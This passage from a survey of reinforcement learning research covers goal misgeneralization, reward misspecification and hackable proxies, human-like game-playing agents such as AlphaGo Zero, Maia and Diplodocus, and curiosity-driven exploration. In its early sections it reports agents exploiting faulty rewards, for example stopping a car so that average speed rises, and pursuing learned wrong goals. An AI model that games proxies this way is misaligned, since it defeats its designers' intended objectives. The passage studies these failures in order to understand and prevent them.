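Another agent kept pursuing the wrong goal even though it could see itself losing points. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained points for the right sphere, lost points for a wrong one, and could observe its past rewards. During training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

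The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed it, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of skill, and it did less harm.

The reward was again correct, and the agent learned the wrong objective. But its training also included a side task of predicting the partner's position. The task didn't reward the agent for following the partner, though it may have made the partner easier to rely on than the reward signal.

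This case is more informative than most because other researchers had built the agent for a different purpose. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their other examples to show the failure. In one, an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to collect shields because monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes it destroyed the monsters and went on collecting shields, when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem. A designed example like this shows that a correct reward isn't enough to ensure that an agent learns the right goal, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong when nobody is trying to make it fail.

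### More capable agents and faulty rewards

A great advantage of simulations is that researchers can write down the true reward and measure it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to test whether more capable agents do more harm when the specified objective is wrong. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks and trained networks of different sizes on them. In each task, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the smallest.

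| Task | Fault in the reward | True reward fell with size | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
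| Riverraid (Atari) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The abrupt changes came when networks above a certain size learned a different strategy. In the third traffic example, the network controlled a car on a slip road leading to a highway. Smaller networks drove the car onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down.

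Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one more is trying to join. If it joins at 20 metres per second and slows the others to 28, the average speed of all 21 cars is 27.6. If it stops and the others travel at 30, the average is 28.6, although the stopped car never reaches its destination. Engineers who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this behaviour.

In most of the tasks, the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated, even for the trained networks. A proxy (a measurable stand-in for what designers want) can therefore look reliable on the behaviour seen so far and still fail when a system behaves in a new way. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network. Every detector they report did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

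Whether some of these results count as harmful depends on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as worse because the true reward included a penalty for the political damage of acting before the danger was visible. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, but the treatment cost more. Many people would prefer those policies, though hardly anyone would defend stopping the car.

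### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Designers would like a proxy that stays safe however capable the agent becomes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected return while lowering the expected true return. A true reward with return $J_1$ and a proxy with return $J_2$ are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

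$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot makes a definite choice about whether to clean each room.

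This safety disappears if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy scores the first policy higher, at 0.6 points a day against 0.5, but the second is worth more to the owner, at 1.5 against 0.6.

The main theorem shows that this always happens in a finite Markov decision process if the agent can make any small change to its action probabilities. The only unhackable proxies are then those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum,

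$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}$ is the occupancy measure that Ho and Ermon's method matches, a discounted count of each action in each state. A small change of policy shifts these counts slightly. Unless the two rewards favour exactly the same shifts, some shift will raise one return and lower the other. With true weights of 1 and 1 and proxy weights of 1 and 0, for example, adding 0.1 to the first count and taking 0.2 from the second raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true return by 0.1.

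Designers can almost never meet this condition, because a proxy that ranks every policy correctly would have to capture everything they care about. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, according to a second theorem.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small error in this second theorem, which also requires that the policies' counts don't all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only agree with the true reward, reverse it or treat both policies alike. The main theorem still holds, and the paper derives it from a more general theory that also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. The theory shows that these agents, too, will almost always rank some pair of policies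 in the wrong order.

However, the theorem requires only one badly ranked pair of policies, which the agent may never come across, so a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a dishwashing robot whose reward undervalues solving climate change. This hardly matters, because the robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Four of the nine faulty rewards in the table did no harm as the networks grew. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and proposes one based on proxies that correlate with the true reward.

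### Preventing and predicting the wrong goal

Even a perfect reward would not solve the problem of the coin. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when ordinary training can produce this kind of failure. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and the return in each maze is between 0 and 1. A policy that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average compared with the best policy. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may stop at this policy, which could fail almost every time once the cheese is usually somewhere else.

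Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes, looking for those with the highest regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes. If training brings the worst-case regret to within 0.01 of the lowest achievable, the policy will be within 0.01 of the best on any mixture of the available mazes.

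In grid-world experiments, existing methods based on this idea were more robust than training on randomly chosen mazes, though agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal. The guarantee requires a reward that is correct in the situations that reveal a wrong goal and a simulator that can produce those situations, so it doesn't cover differences that nobody thought to include.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether one can predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to fetch objects such as a red cross in small mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours or shapes it had never seen. The agents' choices were consistent enough that the researchers could use some of an agent's choices to give each object a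 single score and, in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, correctly predict which object the agent would choose more often.

Shape generally mattered more than colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so no simple rule predicts which feature an agent will follow.

Agents still valued features of their first target after a second stage of training that gave no reward for those features, so the last target an agent trained on didn't reliably predict what it would pursue. If the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's new features. Reversing the order of the targets could significantly change an agent's final preferences. Brown and Young chose a toy setting of small mazes so that they could vary the training systematically, and they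 don't show that larger systems behave the same way.

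## How closely trained systems resemble people, from 2016

An agent that learns the right goal may still pursue it in ways that no person would. This matters if people have to work with it, learn from it or guess what it will do next. Researchers judge how closely a system resembles people by how often it predicts a person's next action, what human observers think of its behaviour, and whether it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people.

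Prediction is the most common measure, but a high score doesn't mean that a system behaves like the person. Suppose that in some chess position a player makes the right move 60% of the time and each of four blunders 10% of the time. A program that always makes the right move matches the player 60% of the time and never blunders. A perfect imitator, which picks among the five moves with the player's own probabilities, makes the same move as the player only

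$$0.6^2+4\times0.1^2=40\%$$

of the time.

Scoring the program's probabilities, not just the move it ranks first, reduces this problem. The log loss averages 1.23 for a program that gives the player's true probabilities and 1.87 for one that gives the right move 96% and each blunder 1%, although both rank the same move first. No predictor can get every move right because, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out, even the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position.

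### Go with and without human games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 at the board game Go. One of AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict the moves of human experts, which is behaviour cloning, and then improved through reinforcement learning. Another learned to estimate who would win. During a game, a search program used both networks to look ahead.

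In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It started from random play and learned as follows:

1. A network looks at the position and gives a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win.
2. A search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, which produces better move probabilities $\pi_a$.
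3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The result $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. The network trains to reduce $(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a$, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The sum in step 4 is the log loss used in cloning, but here the network copies its own search rather than a person's moves. After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days and won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, a similar program whose training had started with human games.

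Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human amateur games. They then tested how well each network predicted the moves of professionals:

| Network | Professional moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days, larger network | 51.3% |

The network trained on human games predicted people's moves best, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also predicted about half of the professionals' moves without having seen a human game. Strong players agree on many moves because those moves are good, so a system can match people's moves through shared skill as well as through imitation.

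AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. But it learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn early, only much later in training. It also discovered corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually played previously unknown variations more often.

### Chess players at a set rating

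McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted the AlphaGo Zero approach to chess but trained the networks to predict the moves people would play. Their system, Maia, consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million online games between players with similar chess ratings, which measure playing strength. The networks covered ratings from 1100 to 1900, and the average on the website that supplied the games was 1525.

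They tested the networks on about 500,000 positions at each rating. They left out opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. Each network did best on players close to the rating it had trained on, matching 50.8% to 52.9% of their moves. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, matched 33% to 41%. Leela, an open-source program that learns by self-play like AlphaGo Zero, matched at most 46%.

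Chess websites often create easier opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine can search. This makes the engine weaker but not more human. Every limited version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players, and the versions that searched furthest predicted human moves best at almost every rating.

Maia was also better than Leela at predicting human mistakes of almost every size, including serious blunders, although good moves were easier to predict than bad ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured the size of a mistake by using Stockfish to estimate how much the move had lowered the player's chance of winning.

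Yet *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Maia networks don't play at the level of the people they predict. The weakest networks seem to play better than the people they imitate when they always choose the most likely move, because this averages away individual mistakes, as in the example with the four blunders. The strongest network plays clearly worse than the 1900-rated players it learned from, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to plan.

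*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one for all ratings, trained on 169 million games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then introduced the latest version, Maia-3. They compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast online games:

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
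| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, which reads a game as a sequence of moves | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-3's gain over Maia-2 is largest for strong players. In a separate test in *Matilda* (2026), Maia-3 matched 61.2% of moves by players rated 2500 to 2800, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. For players rated 900 to 1200, Maia-3 matched 52.1% and Maia-2 matched 48.7%.

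Part of the improvement comes from looking at earlier moves. A chess position, with a few details such as castling rights, meets the Markov condition for the rules of the game, but earlier moves can still help to predict what a person will do, because the person may be in the middle of a plan. Showing Maia-3 the previous seven positions raised its accuracy substantially, while showing it 31 brought no significant further gain. *Otter* (2026) also takes the players' clocks into account. It matched 55.23% of moves in slower games, compared with 47.61% for a version that saw only the position.

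These models describe players of a given strength better than they describe individuals. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) trained Maia-2 further on particular players' games, which raised its average accuracy by 0.5%. The paper treats this small gain as further evidence that move accuracy is a limited measure of playing style.

### Learning Minecraft from web video

Chess websites record every move, but most recordings of skilled behaviour are videos that don't show which keys the person pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to use such videos to train an OpenAI agent that plays Minecraft. The agent uses a keyboard and mouse and acts 20 times a second. Its training began with four steps:

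1. Paid players played the game while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. A labelling network learned to work out each action from the video before and after it. On new recordings it got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web.
4. A policy trained on the labelled videos by behaviour cloning, seeing only what came before each action.

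Labelling is easier than cloning because the labelling network can use what happened next. If a block breaks, the player was probably hitting it, whereas predicting the action beforehand requires inferring what the player wants. The labelling network needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings might have been enough.

The cloned policy could cut down trees, hunt, swim, and climb by jumping and placing a block beneath itself. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Baker and colleagues therefore trained it further on videos of people starting new games, and then with reinforcement learning, using shaping rewards for each item that players need on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Reinforcement learning from a random policy earned almost no reward. Cutting one log takes 60 attack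 actions in a row, and a policy that attacks half the time would manage this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

| Item obtained within 10 minutes | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

These figures measure success rather than resemblance to people, and one can change without the other. After the seventh pass through the web videos, the cloned policy got worse at predicting the paid players' actions, but its play didn't get noticeably worse, and the extra passes made later training more effective.

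### A penalty for departing from human play

During reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for departing from its cloned policy. Without the penalty, it learned to collect logs and make planks, sticks and crafting tables, but got no further. It had probably lost the later skills before it could be rewarded for them.

Jacob and colleagues write this kind of penalty as

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(a)]-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

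Here $Q(a)$ is the expected return from action $a$, and $\tau$ is a policy cloned from people. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the values $Q(a)$ are fixed, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose people choose a cautious move 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, and the bold move is worth 0.2 points more. With $\lambda=1$, the policy chooses the bold move 12% of the time. With $\lambda=0.1$ this rises to 45%, and with $\lambda=0.01$ it is almost 100%. If a move has zero probability under $\tau$, the policy never chooses it, however good it is.

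AlphaStar, a program that reached expert human level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used such a penalty. It started from policies cloned from people and then improved through self-play. Jacob and colleagues quote its developers as saying the penalty was meant to "aid in exploration and to preserve strategic diversity". As in Minecraft, staying close to people was mainly a way to learn to play well.

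Jacob and colleagues wanted programs that were both strong and human-like, so they let Maia look ahead using a search with a similar penalty. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. With a better-chosen penalty, search raised the strongest network's accuracy on 1900-rated players from 53.2% to 54.3%, but when the penalty was too weak, accuracy fell to 52.4%. Many settings made the program both stronger and more human-like, and with some of them it won more than 90% of games against the original network. A likely reason is that good players also plan ahead, which a network without search does poorly.

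### Why self-play fails with human partners

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that won't lose on average against anyone, without using human data. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate, even with unlimited computing power. Many conventions may work, and people use only some of them.

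For example, two cyclists who meet on a narrow path can avoid a crash if both keep left or both keep right. Machines that practise only with each other may settle on keeping left. This works perfectly among themselves, but they would crash every time they met a person who keeps right.

Bakhtin and colleagues studied Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe but can hardly win without each other's support. In their version, players can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, had learned entirely by self-play and was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but badly with others. Jacob and colleagues found that DORA predicted just 29.1% of human orders. Agents that started from a human policy still drifted away from human play when trained without a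 penalty for doing so, and one of them predicted 37.8% of human orders.

Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, used the penalty both in self-play and when choosing its moves. It modeled the other players as having penalties of various sizes, so some stayed close to typical human play and others aimed more at winning. It used a small penalty for most of its own moves, so it was designed more to respond well to people than to imitate them. The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

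| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot, trained against a cloned human policy | 23% | 6 |
| DORA, self-play only | 13% | 32 |

An equal share would be 14.3%. The scores have standard errors of 3 or 4 percentage points, so they don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger.

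Three expert players also judged the agents from records of the games, without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. The experts weren't trying to tell agents from people, so their judgements are evidence that Diplodocus is a good partner, but not necessarily that it is human-like.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

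Each of these systems learned a single game. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) instead presented a model of human behaviour across psychology experiments. The team took a large language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 according to heise online's *Study*, and trained it further on text versions of 160 experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports that Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of training better than existing cognitive models did. Centaur also predicted choices well when a task had a new cover story, a new structure, or came from a new domain. These tests are harder than predicting more people in the same experiments, because the tasks differ from those used in training.

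Centaur also reproduces some human errors. In the two-step task, each first choice usually leads to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and a second choice there may bring a reward. If the reward comes in the unexpected place, a person who plans ahead will change the first choice next time, because the other option usually leads there, while a person who repeats whatever was rewarded will keep the same first choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical paper, accepts that Centaur's own choices in this task reproduce the human mixture of planners, repeaters and people in between.

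But the paper objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for the planning involved. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from people. If so, a good fit to human choices is weak evidence that Centaur makes choices the way people do. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about goals is similar, since very different inner workings can lead to the same behaviour.

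Binz and colleagues had described prediction as a first step towards a theory of cognition, and their 2025 paper includes a case study of how it might lead to one. A language model first proposed a simple rule for how people choose between two products using expert ratings. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. People sometimes preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average, and the new model predicted as well as Centaur while being simple enough for people to understand.

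This gives the critics a mechanism to test, but it comes from the small model and covers only one task. The paper's evidence about Centaur itself is that its internal activity corresponded more closely to human brain activity after the extra training. This goes beyond matching choices, but it doesn't identify the steps either Centaur or a person takes to reach a decision.

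## Curious agents after the Atari results, from 2018

Curious agents have no human policy to stay close to, and some of their habits look reckless. In Montezuma's Revenge, after Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in another Atari game, Pitfall!.

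*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* suggests that the agent may keep returning to dangerous moments, such as jumping over a skull, because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in its past experience. Its curiosity reward shrinks as a sight becomes familiar, somewhat like a reward based on visit counts. Suppose the agent has stood on solid floor 10,000 times and hung in the air above the skull 25 times. With a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits, another moment on the floor earns about 0.01 and another above the skull about 0.2. If many jumps fail early, the agent reaches the moment above the skull less often, so its novelty also fades slowly. In one game that took the agent through 17 rooms, its curiosity reward rose sharply when it lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The formula doesn't measure danger, so an equally rare but harmless sight would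 earn as much.

Dying also carried little penalty for these agents, because their curiosity rewards carried over from one game to the next. Burda and colleagues defend this design with the example of a player who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If it fails, the player loses only the time it takes to replay the game. A cyclist who tries something similar in traffic could be killed.

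### Exploration that ends in destruction

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning covers only ergodic environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens without this assumption. They studied agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that

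$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1 in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$, $V^*$ is the best value achievable from that point, and $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's own policy. This is a modest standard, because it ignores past mistakes. An agent at the bottom of a ravine meets it if no policy could do any better from there.

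Even so, the standard requires the agent to try everything again and again. Suppose an agent has ridden off the end of a pier 50 times and decides never to do it again. One possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the highest possible reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. The same argument applies after every later attempt.

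If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a 1% risk, this is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, the agent will either destroy itself or become unable to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to reach that point.

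The proof assumes that the true environment never permanently offers nearly maximal rewards, although the known agents of this kind try everything even without that assumption. The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to an agent that could run over a pedestrian. But it gives no timescale, and an agent can avoid the problem by giving up the guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues show how this can happen with an agent that weighs outcomes by how likely it believes they are. One action always earns 0.5 points. A second action either earns 1 point from some unknown step onwards or never earns anything, and the agent initially considers the two cases equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent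 stops. It may miss a better action forever, but this seems reasonable to the researchers, one of whom wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height and never tested it.

Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers to the mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the result, and otherwise takes the action it rates best. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the researchers prove that its probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

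Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid with hidden traps, where an agent that fell into one lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps and did better than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts alone, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. The method also needs a mentor who avoids disasters. The mentor need not be an expert, but can still be hard to find in an unfamiliar place.

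### Losing the way back

Even in games, where mistakes do little harm, curious agents often stop exploring before they have seen everything. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, suggest that this happens because agents use up the rewards for novelty, a problem they call detachment. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one. It then enters the eastern maze by chance and explores all of it, drawn by the novelty. The unexplored half of the western maze is still new, but the path to it isn't, so no reward leads the agent back. The agent may also have forgotten the route.

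The second problem, derailment, affects agents that do try to go back to a promising place. Learners usually take some random actions to discover new things. If the place is 200 exact moves away and 1% of moves go wrong, the agent gets there on 13% of attempts. If 5% go wrong, it gets there about once in 28,000 attempts.

Go-Explore replaces the curiosity reward with a memory:

1. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached and how it reached them. To decide whether two game images show the same place, it shrinks them to 11 by 8 grey pixels.
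2. It picks a place from the archive, usually favouring promising ones.
3. It returns there without exploring on the way, for example by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
4. It explores from there with random actions and adds any new places to the archive.
5. After many repetitions, a network trains on the best routes as if they were an expert's demonstrations, so that it can cope with some randomness.

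In Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), *First return, then explore*, the method beat the average human score in all 11 Atari games that the researchers tested to the end, including these four:

| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
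| Solaris | 19,671 | 3,282 | 12,326 |

In a later test, a simulated robot arm earned a reward only for putting an object on the right one of four shelves, two of which had latched doors. A curious learner counted visits using the same definition of a place as Go-Explore. It also got rewards for touching the object, but it never learned to grasp it reliably and never earned the task reward, even with 50 times as much practice. Go-Explore found successful routes for every shelf, and the networks trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials. This is good evidence that the curious learner failed because of how it explored, not because it measured novelty poorly.

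Restoring a saved state also undoes any accident in the simulator, but Cohen and colleagues warn against assuming that mistakes can always be undone. A robot in a real building would have to walk back to a place it had already reached. Penalizing it for damage may not help. *Go-Explore* gives the example of a robot that searches for survivors after a disaster. At first, the robot is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone, so the penalty may teach it to stay still.

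### Separating noise from ignorance

An agent that remembers the way back can still waste its time on randomness. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, express the noisy-TV problem as a sum. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about how the environment works, a well-calibrated learner's average surprise at an observation $s_t$ is

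$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s_t\mid h_t)]=I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)+H(s_t\mid h_t,\theta),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far. The first term is what the learner finds out about the environment, and the second is noise that would remain even if it knew everything about how the environment works. For a coin that the learner knows is fair, the terms are 0 and 1 bit. For a corner with eight equally likely views that never change, they are 3 bits and 0. A good curiosity reward would keep only the first term.

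Random network distillation seemed to stop rewarding agents for watching random events such as coin flips, since both sides of a coin soon become familiar. But a television with thousands of pictures keeps showing new ones. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) gave agents in several games an extra action that filled some or all of the next image with random content. This action trapped both agents that used random network distillation and agents rewarded for plain prediction error.

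Their remedy is to predict the noise and subtract it. A network predicts both the next observation, $\hat\mu$, and the variance of each part of it, $\hat\sigma_i^2$. The reward is

$$r_t=\|s_{t+1}-\hat\mu\|^2-\eta\sum_i\hat\sigma_i^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets how much noise to subtract. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5. The squared error is then always 0.25, and so is the variance, so with $\eta=1$ the reward is zero. The network could avoid all surprise by treating everything as noise, so its training penalises high variance estimates.

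With this reward, agents explored rooms on a grid almost as well with the television as without it. They also kept making progress in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when the other methods failed. However, the size of the penalty mattered a lot. In one grid test, agents found 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With a penalty ten times larger, they found 85 without it and only 5 with it.

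The researchers also found a trap already in the Atari game Bank Heist. The banks move to random places whenever the player leaves the maze, and a curious agent kept leaving and coming back. Subtracting the noise stopped this. Some agents also discovered that the police didn't chase them if they robbed no banks, which gave them very long games to explore in. But subtracting noise relies on variance estimates, which can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer needs them most.

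Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement, which earlier researchers had found too expensive to compute from images. Their method, learning progress monitoring, updates its world model at intervals. A second network $g$ learns from recorded errors how large the previous model's error would have been. The reward is

$$r_t=g(o_t,a_t)-\varepsilon_t,$$

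where $o_t$ is the observation, $a_t$ the action, and $\varepsilon_t$ the logarithm of the current model's error. If $g$ expects 2.0 and the current error is 1.2, the agent earns 0.8. On a random television the two numbers are equal on average, so watching it earns nothing.

In a test with pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random, this reward fell to zero for both kinds after about 150 steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps and rewarded the two kinds differently before then. In a maze with 2,176 reachable positions, agents using learning progress visited an average of 1,348 across three versions, about 95 more than agents using the next-best method, though a rival did slightly better in the version without noise. In Space Invaders, adding the television lowered the new method's score by 3.9%, while the method that had been best without the television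 lost its entire score. Hou and colleagues added most of this noise themselves, so the results show resistance to a known kind of trap in simulated worlds.

### Twenty-four rewards compared

Most of these papers compare a new reward with a handful of others, each with its own learning algorithm. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same learner. Some rewarded curiosity about what would happen next, some rewarded visits to rarely seen states, and others rewarded actions with distinguishable results. The learner first explored without a task and built a model of its world. A separate policy then learned each task by practising inside that model. The researchers compared the policy's score with that of a learner whose exploration was guided by the task from the start.

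On 25 control tasks, which mostly involve moving simulated bodies, many of the rewards matched the task-guided learner. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, the best one reached only 51% of the task-guided learner's score, and many of the rewards outside the curiosity group did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suggest that Craftax is harder because its goals build on each other. A stone pickaxe, for example, requires several earlier steps, and the learner has to remember which it has completed. Learning from images doesn't seem to explain the gap, because learners that saw a walking body only through a camera still did well.

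Simple rewards often did as well as complicated ones. Across nine settings, plain prediction error in the learner's own features gave an average gain of 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for the intrinsic curiosity module of 2017. Adding a second kind of memory did help. A reward called Never Give Up multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the learner's whole life. After 500,000 steps of practice on the Craftax task, a learner that had explored with this reward scored 15.8. One that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. However, the exploration had taken 5 million steps, so it saves practice only if exploring takes few resources or the same model is used for several tasks.

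### Curiosity in language models

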